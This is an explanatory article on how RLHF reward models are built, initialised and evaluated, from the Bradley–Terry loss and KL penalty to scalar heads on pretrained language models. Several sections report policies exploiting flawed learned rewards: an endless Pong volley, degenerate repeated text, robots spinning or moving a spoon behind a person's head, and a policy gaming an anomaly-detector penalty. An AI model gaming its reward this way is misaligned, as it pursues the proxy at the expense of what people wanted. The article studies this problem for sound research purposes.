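# How reward models for learning from human preferences are initialised and structured

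## What is a reward model, and what must be decided when building one?

A reward model is a learned function that gives a number to a piece of behaviour, such as two seconds of a simulated robot's movement or a chatbot's answer to a question. Engineers train it to give higher numbers to behaviour that people prefer. The number then serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a program called the policy adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

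Reward models exist because many goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down. For example, nobody has a formula that uses a robot's sensor readings to determine whether an egg is well scrambled. A person could watch the robot and reward it directly, but reinforcement learning may need thousands of hours of experience, which is more than anyone could watch. A reward model learns from a small sample of the person's judgements, then provides the rewards in their place.

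### From comparisons to a trained policy

The modern form of the procedure comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. It has three steps:

1. People compare two pieces of behaviour. In the 2017 experiments contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, called a tie, or passed. A typical answer took them three to five seconds.
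2. Engineers fit a reward model to the comparisons, by ordinary supervised learning.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to score well on the reward model.

People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. The reward model scored the rest.

Christiano and colleagues found that people compared clips far more consistently than they scored them, which is one reason to ask for comparisons instead of scores. On the robotics tasks, a reward model that learned to predict comparisons also worked much better than one that learned to predict the true scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, neither was consistently better. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to language models, programs that write text by predicting one word or word fragment (a "token") at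 a time. They also tried ratings from 1 to 10, but two good labellers would often use the scale differently, and scores drifted during training as labellers got used to the policy's improving output.

The steps can run once or in a loop. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model had no data from the situations that the policy reached later. On the game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. Ziegler and colleagues gathered labels continuously for their summarisation tasks, which improved the summaries but made the system very hard to debug. As a compromise, they recommended collecting a large batch of labels, training the reward model, freezing it, training the policy, and then repeating the process. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*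 (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used batches of this kind.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To fit numbers to comparisons, one needs an assumption about how the numbers produce the choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It takes the probability that a person prefers A to B to be the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

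Chess ratings work in much the same way, because the gap between two players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. For a video clip, r is the sum of the rewards at each moment. For a language model, r is usually one number for the whole response, given the prompt.

Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all comparisons:

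$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives response A a reward of 2.0 and response B a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is about 0.82. If the person did prefer A, the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the person preferred B, the loss is about 1.70, and the correction to the two scores is more than four times as strong. A comparison that the reward model already predicts correctly and with confidence hardly changes the model.

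The Bradley–Terry assumption is rough because it implies that a person's chance of picking the worse item falls towards zero as the gap in reward grows, while real labellers make mistakes at some constant rate, however obvious the answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, which keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to pick the best of four texts and used the same formula with four terms in the denominator.

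### What the comparisons leave open

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that adding the same constant to every score therefore leaves every probability unchanged. Rewards of 12.0 and 10.5 give a probability of 0.82, as do rewards of 2.0 and 0.5. For language models, the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt without affecting the loss, because the two responses in a comparison usually answer the same prompt. A reward of 3 for an answer to one question and 2 for an answer to another is therefore not evidence that the first answer is better.

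The loss does depend on the scale of the rewards. Doubling both rewards in the example, to 4.0 and 1.0, raises the predicted probability to 0.95. But when the labels all agree, widening the gap between the rewards always lowers the loss, and the spread of the scores depends on label noise, regularisation and when training stops. Two reward models can therefore rank every response identically but produce rewards of very different sizes.

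So engineers fix the reward's offset and scale in a separate step. Christiano and colleagues normalised rewards to zero mean and constant standard deviation. Ziegler and colleagues normalised them to mean 0 and variance 1 over responses from the starting language model. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. Ziegler and colleagues also needed a known scale because they gave a fixed reward of −1 to any text that failed to end properly within the length limit, and the severity of that penalty depends on what ordinary rewards are.

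### The penalty for drifting away

A reward model has seen only a narrow range of behaviour, and a policy under training will leave that range if leaving it pays. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy for positive sentiment with nothing to hold it back, it produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly". The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

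Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy under training and ρ the model it started from. The fraction is the probability of the response under π divided by its probability under ρ. Averaged over the policy's own responses, its logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another and is zero when the two are identical. This penalty lowers the policy's reward for writing responses that were improbable under its starting model, and β sets the penalty's strength. If the policy has become 100 times as likely to write a particular summary, the logarithm is 4.6. With β at 0.1, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for news articles, the penalty lowers that summary's reward by 0.46, nearly half a standard deviation of reward.

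Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its output close to the outputs the reward model was trained on. According to Lambert, most RLHF systems still used the penalty as of 2026. It does not remove the risk of overoptimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while people like the results less and less.

With the penalty in place, one can write down the policy that training is heading for, even if training rarely gets all the way there:

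$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A constant added to all rewards for a prompt cancels out of this expression, but doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The scale of a reward model therefore matters in practice even when its rankings are perfect.

### Four design choices

This leaves open what kind of function r should be. Anyone building a reward model has to decide which representation it computes the reward from, which weights it starts from, what produces the final number, and whether it shares weights with the policy.

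One decision is how the reward model represents its input. The earlier systems that Christiano and colleagues built on used a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of hand-coded features, and learned only the weights from preferences. Christiano and colleagues instead used neural networks that learned useful features from raw observations (the last four, in the Atari games). In a language model, the representation comes from the backbone, a large network, usually pretrained on a lot of text, that turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers.

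The starting weights can be random, in which case the reward model learns everything about the task from the comparisons, or they can come from a model already trained on something else. Ziegler and colleagues started from a pretrained language model, reasoning that a reward model for text "needs to understand language". Stiennon and colleagues started from a language model that had also been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example responses, in their case summaries of Reddit posts. These first two choices are hard to separate in practice, because adopting a pretrained backbone settles both the representation and nearly all of the starting weights.

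By default, the score comes from a scalar head, a small and usually linear final layer on top of the backbone. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes scalar reward models from generative ones, which are language models that write out a judgement from which one then takes a score or a choice. An implicit reward model has no scalar head either. Rearranging the formula for the ideal policy above gives the reward, up to a constant for each prompt, as β log(π/ρ), which can be computed from the two language models alone.

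Ziegler and colleagues tried several times to share weights between the reward model and the policy, but could not get it to work. They had reasons to try: both tasks depend on understanding the same text, a shared network would save computation, and a reward model that improved along with the policy might be harder to exploit. But they had at most 60,000 labelled samples for the reward model and 2 million episodes for the policy. The shared network had to go over the labels many times to keep up on both tasks, and it overfitted. They therefore kept two separate networks, each starting from the same language model. Their failure is evidence about this data imbalance more than about weight sharing in general.

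### How to judge a reward model

The easiest test to run is preference accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred item higher. Guessing gives 50%. The highest accuracy achievable in practice is well below 100%, because people disagree about which item is better. In a study by Stiennon and colleagues, researchers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. A reward model with 70% accuracy on such data may predict preferences nearly as well as a person does.

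A reward model that is accurate on familiar data may be less accurate elsewhere, so researchers also measure accuracy out of distribution, on comparisons unlike those in training. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. The larger one, with 6.7 billion parameters, agreed with the labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the labellers agreed with each other (66.9%). But it was biased towards longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by making it shorter, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time.

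Two public benchmarks recur in this literature. *RewardBench* (2024) measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, on chat, reasoning and safety prompts that include out-of-distribution queries. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) covers six domains. In five of them, it measures how often the model gives the top score to the one correct response among four, so guessing gets 25%. The sixth has questions with several right answers and uses its own scoring.

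The most direct way to test a reward model is to use it and evaluate the outputs. One can train a policy on it and ask people to rate the results, but this is expensive, and the ratings also depend on luck in the reinforcement learning run. A simpler method is best-of-n, which samples n responses from a language model, scores them all with the reward model, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Little besides the reward model can go wrong, because no weights change.

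Benchmark scores predict rather well how a reward model will perform in best-of-n selection, but they are much weaker predictors of how well it will train a policy. Malik and colleagues ran 113 reward models on sets of 16 responses and found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's average score on their benchmark and the quality of the responses it selected. They also trained one starting policy against 17 reward models with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The lowest-scoring reward models produced poor policies, but among those built from the same starting model as the policy and trained on similar prompts, benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about equally good results. Reward models built from a different starting model than the policy did worse, and some with top benchmark scores often failed to improve the policy at all. Malik and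 colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model instead of downloading that reward model's weights.

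## How were reward models for agents built before pretraining, and were they linear?

Some early reward models for agents were linear, but the best-known ones, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017, were small neural networks trained from scratch. Later work on Atari games and simulated robots followed their design.

A linear reward cannot capture anything its features leave out. A neural network can learn its own features, but it can also learn a wrong rule that fits nearly all of the labels.

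### Linear rewards

Knox and Stone published TAMER, an early system of this kind, in 2009. A person watches an agent and gives it numeric feedback, and TAMER fits a model, typically a weighted sum of features, that predicts the numbers. This is ordinary regression, so it does not need the Bradley–Terry model. TAMER's tasks were simple enough for an agent to learn quickly. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) note in *PEBBLE* that learning from numeric feedback has been hard to scale because people cannot score behaviour reliably.

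Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used comparisons instead. They wanted to learn how people would like a car to drive. Many people cannot demonstrate an aggressive manoeuvre, let alone score one, but they can watch two trajectories and pick the better one. The reward of a trajectory ξ is a weighted sum of its features φ, and only the weights w are unknown:

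$$r(\xi) = w \cdot \phi(\xi) = w_1\phi_1(\xi) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(\xi)$$

Putting this into the Bradley–Terry model gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (\phi(A) - \phi(B))\big)$$

which is logistic regression on the difference between the two trajectories' features.

For example, suppose a system describes each segment of driving by its speed and its lane deviation (how far the car strays from the middle of the lane), and the current weights are 1 for speed and −2 for lane deviation.

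| Segment | Speed | Lane deviation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 |

B's reward is higher by 0.3, so the model predicts that a person will prefer B with probability σ(0.3), or about 0.57. Suppose the person does prefer B. One gradient step of size 1 adds the following to the weights:

$$(1 - 0.57) \times \big(\phi(B) - \phi(A)\big) = 0.43 \times (-0.3,\ -0.3) \approx (-0.13,\ -0.13)$$

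The new weights are about (0.87, −2.13), and the predicted probability of choosing B rises to 0.59. Both weights moved by the same amount because the segments differ by 0.3 in each feature. This answer alone is not enough to tell whether the person dislikes speed or drifting out of the lane. Comparing two segments with equal speeds would be more informative, because only the weight on lane deviation would change.

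### Why linearity suited these systems

The most obvious benefit of a linear reward is that it needs few labels, since a reward with two features has only two numbers to learn. This matters because each comparison gives at most one bit of information, and people get tired of answering questions.

The loss is also easy to minimise because it is a convex function of the weights, both for each comparison and when summed over many. Gradient descent therefore cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution, as it can when the reward model is a neural network, whose loss is not guaranteed to be convex.

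Linearity also makes it easier to choose the next question. In the example, someone who never makes mistakes picks B if their two weights add up to less than zero, and A if they add up to more. The question therefore divides all possible weights along a straight line, and the answer rules out one side. If every answer halved the remaining possibilities, ten answers would leave less than a thousandth of them. Real answers are noisy, so a system makes the rejected weights less probable instead of ruling them out.

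Sadigh and colleagues built on this idea with a system that keeps a probability distribution over the weights and generates the pair of trajectories whose comparison should remove the most volume from it. The trajectories have to obey the car's dynamics, so every comparison shows driving that is physically possible. The distribution is log-concave, so it has no separate peaks, and they proved a bound on how many rounds of questions the method needs to converge. In simulated driving, the method found the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions actively or did not generate new ones. They then tried it with real people.

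Finally, an engineer can read the weights. If they are 1 for speed and −2 for distance from the middle of the lane, increasing that distance by 0.1 lowers the reward as much as 0.2 of extra speed raises it. A positive weight on distance from the middle would be an obvious mistake.

### What happens when a feature is missing

Suppose the person in the example preferred B because segment A passed too close to a cyclist, and no feature measures the distance to cyclists. The gradient step still lowers the weights on speed and lane deviation, because it has nothing else to change. If fast segments tend to pass close to cyclists, the weight on speed will keep falling, and the car will drive slowly even on an empty road.

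More labels do not solve this problem, because two segments with the same speed and lane deviation always get the same reward. The model therefore gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, even if one of them hits the cyclist.

The form of a feature matters too. If a passenger likes a speed of 0.7 and dislikes anything faster or slower, no single weight on speed can express this. An engineer can add the distance from 0.7 as a feature and keep the reward linear in its weights, but has to think of that feature first. In the driving study, the rewards learned for different participants were similar, and distinguishing their tastes may have required richer features.

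Hand-chosen features are still useful. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, added response length, toxicity, signs of refusal and similarity to the prompt to reward models built on pretrained language models. On a dataset of chatbot answers, this raised ROC-AUC (a measure of ranking quality where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84.

### Networks trained from scratch

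Christiano and colleagues followed the same basic approach as Akrour and colleagues, whose earlier work assumed a linear reward and dealt with small discrete problems and continuous ones with four degrees of freedom. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, and to play Atari games from the screen. Four Atari frames contain 28,224 pixel values at the resolution they used.

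They built two kinds of network:

| | Simulated robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Current observation and action | Last four frames, 84 × 84 pixels each |
| Network | Two layers of 64 units | Four convolutional layers, then a layer of 64 units |
| Output | One number per time step | One number per time step |
| Length of each clip | 1.5 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| Human labels | 700 | 5,500 |
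| Standard deviation of the normalised reward | 1 | 0.05 |

A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image to detect local patterns. The four layers here had 16 filters each, which were 7, 5, 3 and 3 pixels wide and moved 3, 2, 1 and 1 pixels at a time. Both networks used leaky ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and shrink negative ones to a hundredth of their size. These units make the networks non-linear. Without them, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

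The Atari network has roughly 65,000 weights if its convolutions use no padding, about a hundred thousand times fewer than the larger summarisation reward model of Stiennon and colleagues. Christiano and colleagues "pretrained" the Atari reward model for 200 passes before reinforcement learning began, but only on comparisons from the same game, so it had to learn from them both what the game's objects look like and which events are good. The researchers blacked out the score so that the network could not read it off the screen.

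Overfitting was a constant risk with so few labels, so Christiano and colleagues penalised large weights and adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. In the Atari network they also used dropout, which switches off random units during training.

They usually trained an ensemble of three networks, each on its own random resample of the comparisons. They normalised each network's output separately and averaged the results. They also used the ensemble to choose which pairs to show people. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those on which the three networks' predictions differed most. This was a crude approximation of the calculation that linear rewards make possible, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

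With 700 human labels, the robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic labels generated from the true reward, they did slightly better than robots trained on it directly, perhaps because the learned reward also rewarded behaviour that usually comes just before success. The Atari games were harder. On Pong and BeamRider, agents trained with 3,300 synthetic labels matched or nearly matched agents trained on the game's own score. On Breakout and Space Invaders, they improved a lot but never reached that level.

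The networks could also learn goals that nobody had a formula for. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

All of this depended on collecting labels throughout training. The endless Pong volleys came from a reward model that was trained only on early labels and captured only part of the true reward.

### Later versions of the design

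Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used the same convolutional network on nine games, with up to 6,800 labels. They dropped the ensemble because choosing questions by disagreement worked no better than choosing at random and slowed down training. To limit overfitting, they added random noise to the pixels and a penalty on large rewards. They also started the agent from human demonstrations, which made a large difference in games that require a lot of exploration, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, where preferences alone led to no progress.

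Researchers tried to avoid training the reward model's visual features from scratch. Copying the policy's weights into the reward model made training unstable, and so did sharing weights between the two. Using parts of a network pretrained on small photographs slightly reduced the number of labels needed on a few games.

Comparisons also limited what the reward model could learn about the size of rewards. A clip worth 10 points and a clip worth 100 both beat a clip worth 1, and the label is the same in each case. The model needs other comparisons linking the 10-point and 100-point clips to learn the difference between them. Human labellers caused a different problem by trying to be helpful. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes benefit from missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart.

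PEBBLE (Lee et al., 2021) requires fewer labels and again uses an ensemble of three networks. The "unsupervised pre-training" in its name applies to the agent, not the reward model. Before anyone gives feedback, the agent receives an artificial reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited. The first clips people see then show varied behaviour instead of random twitching, which makes the comparisons more informative. PEBBLE also stores all the agent's past experience and recalculates the rewards for that experience whenever the reward model changes, so it remains useful.

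On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 synthetic labels matched the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. A reimplementation of the 2017 method did not match its own true-reward counterpart, even with more labels. In a separate test with human feedback, Lee and colleagues taught a simulated robot to backflip with 50 comparisons. The 2017 work used 900, but the simulators and trainers differed, so the two numbers are only roughly comparable.

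### Were these networks linear?

The reward models in the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues were neural networks, tiny by the standards of language models but not linear. Their successors in the work of Ibarz and colleagues and in PEBBLE were not linear either. A common description of this history is therefore right that the models were simple but wrong about their linearity. For example, *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) states that earlier work on agents "generally relied on simple (often linear) reward models", citing the 2017 paper and one by Knox and Stone.

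The confusion is understandable, because the work that Christiano and colleagues extended did use linear rewards. They also acknowledge that a simpler model would have been enough for their robotics tasks, where the true rewards were at most quadratic in the network's inputs. They used a network so that the same design would work for goals such as backflips.

A linear last layer does not make the reward a linear function of the input. The Atari network's final step takes a weighted sum of 64 features learned from pixels, so the reward is linear in those features but highly non-linear in the pixels. Reward models for language usually end in the same way, so the main differences between them and the 2017 networks are their size and starting weights.

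### High accuracy, poor behaviour

A network can fit the comparisons well and still be a bad reward function. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) examined which parts of the input affected learned rewards and found that the rewards often relied on accidental aspects of the environment. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured how much harm this can cause in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*.

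Tien and colleagues ran their main experiments on three simulated robots: one reaches for a target, one feeds a person with a spoon, and one scratches an itch on a person's arm. To get behaviour of varying quality, they took an expert policy and replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones. A program then compared pairs of complete trajectories using the true reward, so there were no labelling mistakes. The reward models were networks with layers of 128 and 64 units, trained from scratch on 780, 7,140 or 52,326 comparisons. The researchers then trained a policy on each learned reward and measured how often it succeeded.

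| Task | Preference accuracy (52,326 comparisons) | Success, learned reward (780 comparisons) | Success, learned reward (52,326 comparisons) | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 4% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 0% | 1% | 97% |

The reinforcement learning algorithm did not cause the failures, because it found behaviour with a high learned reward. On all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failing policy than for the successful one. In the feeding task, for example, the failing policy earned an average learned reward of 277, while the policy trained on the true reward earned 124.

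For example, in most of the feeding robot's training data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The true reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the mouth, but the network learned to reward movement in one direction, which is nearly the same while the spoon is in front of the face. The policy then moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The network had learned a nearly linear reward on this feature, even though its architecture allowed it to learn the correct one. The data contained too few examples from behind the head to show where the slope should change sign.

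The reaching robot learned to fold its arm and spin. In the training data, fast rotation was slightly correlated with high reward, so the network learned to predict slightly higher reward for faster rotation. This barely mattered in the held-out comparisons, which came from the same kind of data. But a policy under training can spin much faster than anything in those comparisons, and at those speeds this small effect grows into a large predicted reward.

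Tien and colleagues also found that removing irrelevant inputs, such as the joints' angular velocities, greatly improved the reaching robot. It did not help the feeding robot, whose error involved a relevant input.

Hiding a relevant input from the reward model did the same kind of damage as leaving a feature out of a linear reward. In a feeding set-up where the learned reward had led to 97% success, hiding the information about the food cut success to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that information, so the failures came from the reward model lacking it.

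The robot still did not learn to scratch with more data, a larger network, perfect labels and no irrelevant inputs. Performance improved sharply only when the researchers added a hand-written feature indicating whether the robot had just scratched successfully. The network already had the measurements needed to work this out, but it did not learn to combine them. This result is the strongest evidence in these experiments for the older practice of writing features by hand.

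A larger network did not reliably help either. Tien and colleagues estimated each learned reward's distance from the true reward using EPIC, a measure that ignores differences that do not affect which policy is best. A network with three layers of 256 units was closer to the true reward than the usual smaller one on the training data (0.21 against 0.23), but further away on the behaviour that policies produced during reinforcement learning (0.71 against 0.60).

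Accuracy on held-out data was a poor predictor of these problems. When the researchers added noise to the labels, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. They also tried penalising the policy for leaving the training data, much as the KL penalty does for language models. The penalty relied on a separate network that estimated how unusual each state was, and the policy learned to exploit that network too.

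The one exception was HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, for which the learned rewards were roughly right given at least 7,140 comparisons. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the network's inputs.

In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues tried to correct such mistakes with fresh labels. They ran 50 rounds in which they added comparisons involving ten new trajectories from the current policy, but the policies still performed poorly. Ibarz and colleagues had been more successful with fresh labels, and found lasting exploitation only when they stopped updating the reward model. This may be partly because they compared clips lasting 1.7 seconds, while Tien and colleagues compared complete trajectories, which make it harder to tell which moment was bad.

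*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) studies the same problem in reward models that receive no new labels. The paper calls the problem "reward confusion", where a reward model comes to depend on a spurious correlation in its training data.

### Training a new agent on an old reward model

Even when an agent behaves well, its reward model may not be good enough to train another agent. The first agent and the reward model are trained together, and fresh labels correct the reward model's mistakes as the agent encounters them. A new agent starts by behaving randomly, and the final reward model may no longer score that behaviour sensibly.

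Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from their most successful run on each game, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents trained alongside their reward model, and it did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. The predicted reward kept rising while the actual score collapsed, which is a clear case of overoptimisation.

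McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied the effect more closely in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. On HalfCheetah, they trained reward models with two layers of 256 units on 2,000 synthetic comparisons. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how much the first agent practised between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. They ran the process ten times for each setting, then trained five new agents on each frozen reward model.

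More practice made the first agent better but the new agents worse. A skilled first agent produces mostly good clips, so the comparisons contain little information about how to get from bad running to good running, which a beginner needs to learn. When the first agent had less practice, its clips covered the whole range of quality. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model overfits to the high-reward region, though they did not test this directly.

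This result can be reconciled with the HalfCheetah exception in the experiments of Tien and colleagues if the range of behaviour in the data matters more than the number of labels, because their comparisons included everything from expert running to random movement. HalfCheetah's true reward is also nearly linear, since it is forward speed minus a penalty for large actions. A linear reward with those two features could have represented it exactly. The network's flexibility brought no benefit on this task, and it left the learned reward unconstrained where data was scarce.

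Averaging several networks can reduce the problem. McKinney and colleagues used a 20-by-20 grid divided by a wall with a narrow gap, where the agent earns reward for staying in one half. The first agent rarely visits the other half, so the comparisons hardly constrain the reward there, and a single network sometimes gave a very high reward to a cell whose true reward was zero. Some new agents headed for such cells and earned almost no true reward. With an ensemble of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the first.

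The ensemble helps because its five networks make different mistakes where they have no data. If their errors were fully independent, averaging the networks would shrink the typical error by a factor of √5, about 2.2, making a false peak less likely to exceed the real reward. The first agent performed about the same with or without the ensemble, so testing only that agent would have missed the benefit. McKinney and colleagues caution that ensembles, and shorter training of the first agent, may not help in the same way on larger problems.

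## How is a pretrained language model turned into a reward model?

Engineers copy the language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the result on comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues built their reward models this way in 2019. In *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, Lambert still describes this design as the most common.

### The construction, step by step

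A language model splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, the top layer produces a list of numbers called the final representation. The output layer multiplies this list by a matrix to score every token in the vocabulary, and the model then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. In the GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues used, the representation has 1,280 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the matrix has about 64 million entries.

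Turning such a model into a reward model takes six steps:

1. Copy the model, including its weights.
2. Remove the output layer, which predicts the next token.
3. Attach a linear layer with one output, the scalar head. For this GPT-2 model, the head needs only 1,280 weights and a bias. The weights usually start out random.
4. Feed in the prompt followed by the response, and take the representation at the last real token.
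5. Train the head and the backbone together on human comparisons.
6. Normalise the rewards.

The reward is then

$$r(x, y) = w \cdot h(x, y) + b$$

where x is the prompt, y the response, h(x, y) the representation at the last token, w the head's weights and b its bias.

The last token matters because, in GPT-style models, the representation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last one can reflect the whole response. Programs score many texts at once and add meaningless padding tokens to the shorter ones. If the padding comes after the text, the program has to find the last real token, which Lambert's example code does by counting the real tokens. Stiennon and colleagues put the padding before the text, so the text always ended at the final position.

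Putting the reward into the Bradley–Terry model gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h(x,A) - h(x,B))\big)$$

The bias cancels. The formula is the same as for the linear driving reward, with h in place of the hand-coded features, but here training changes the features as well as their weights.

Suppose h has only two numbers, with h(x, A) = (2, 1), h(x, B) = (1, 2) and w = (0.5, −0.2). Leaving out b, the rewards are 0.8 and 0.1, so the model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability σ(0.7), or about 0.67. If the person does prefer A, a gradient step of size 1 adds 0.33 × (1, −1) to w, just as it would for a linear reward. The loss would also fall if h(x, A) moved in the direction of w, by 0.33 × (0.5, −0.2), and h(x, B) moved the opposite way. Backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight affects the loss, converts these movements into small changes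 to the weights throughout the backbone.

Reward model training changes the weights only slightly because engineers choose a low learning rate. For their model with 6.7 billion parameters, Stiennon and colleagues used a peak rate of 0.00012 in pretraining and a starting rate 24 times lower, 0.000005, for the reward model.

Training is also short, normally a single pass over the data for a reward model built on a language model. Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, went over their first Atari comparisons 200 times. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues found that more passes quickly led to overfitting, while changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference.

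A reward model can overfit even in a single pass over the data if the same response appears in many comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons, and each response appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted within one pass. They solved this by using all the comparisons for a prompt in the same update, which also saved a lot of computation because the network had to process each response only once.

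The last step, normalisation, needs no further training. Subtracting a mean μ from every reward and dividing by a standard deviation s is the same as replacing w with w/s and b with (b − μ)/s. Ouyang and colleagues adjusted only the bias, so that responses written by their labellers had an average reward of 0.

### The 2019 version

Ziegler and colleagues added a linear layer to a pretrained model, as Radford and colleagues had done in 2018 to classify text with the first GPT model. They started from a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters and 36 layers. For tasks where the policy had to continue a passage of fiction in a certain style, they first trained this model further on books. They then added the linear layer, with randomly initialised weights, and trained for one pass over the labels.

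In the runs where labels kept arriving during policy training, the reward model was trained 20 times, once before the policy started learning and 19 more times as labels accumulated. Each time, training started again from the original language model with a new randomly initialised layer, and made one pass through all the labels collected so far. The earliest labels were therefore used to train all 20 reward models, but each model was trained on them only once.

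These restarts are one reason normalisation was necessary. Each new reward model could have had a different offset and scale, which would have changed the policy's goal mid-training. Normalising each one on the original model's responses kept the rewards comparable across retrainings.

The method needed few labels for simple goals. People preferred continuations from the policy trained using 5,000 labels over continuations from the original model 88% of the time when the goal was a positive mood, and 86% of the time when it was vivid description.

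### Why the policy and the reward model are separate networks

Ziegler and colleagues could not get one network with two output layers to work as both policy and reward model, even though the two start from the same weights. They attributed this to the imbalance in their data, which had at least 33 policy episodes for every label. A shared network trained on both at the same pace would go over each label at least 33 times, far more than a reward model of this kind can be trained on without overfitting. They gave the same reason for starting each new reward model from the original language model rather than from the partly trained policy.

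Some later systems no longer have this imbalance. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for its open chat models, according to its report *Llama 2* (2023). Each PPO run lasted 200 to 400 rounds of 512 responses, or about 100,000 to 200,000 responses. The comparisons outnumbered the responses in a run by at least seven to one, yet Meta kept the networks separate.

Keeping the reward model separate from the policy also allows it to be frozen, so the policy trains against a fixed target. In a shared network, every update to the policy could also change the rewards. Separate networks can also differ in size, and one reward model can be used to train several policies.

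### The value function often starts as a copy of the reward model

PPO needs another network that outputs a single number, the value function. At every token, it estimates the reward that the finished response will receive. The reward model gives the policy a reward only at the end of a response, so these estimates help PPO determine which tokens contributed to it. Suppose the estimate is 0.2 halfway through a summary and the finished summary receives 0.9. The reward is 0.7 higher than expected, so PPO makes the tokens chosen after that point more likely.

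A value function has the same structure as a reward model, except that it outputs a number at every token rather than only at the last. The reward model learns from human comparisons and then stays fixed, while the value function learns from the rewards the policy receives and keeps learning as the policy changes.

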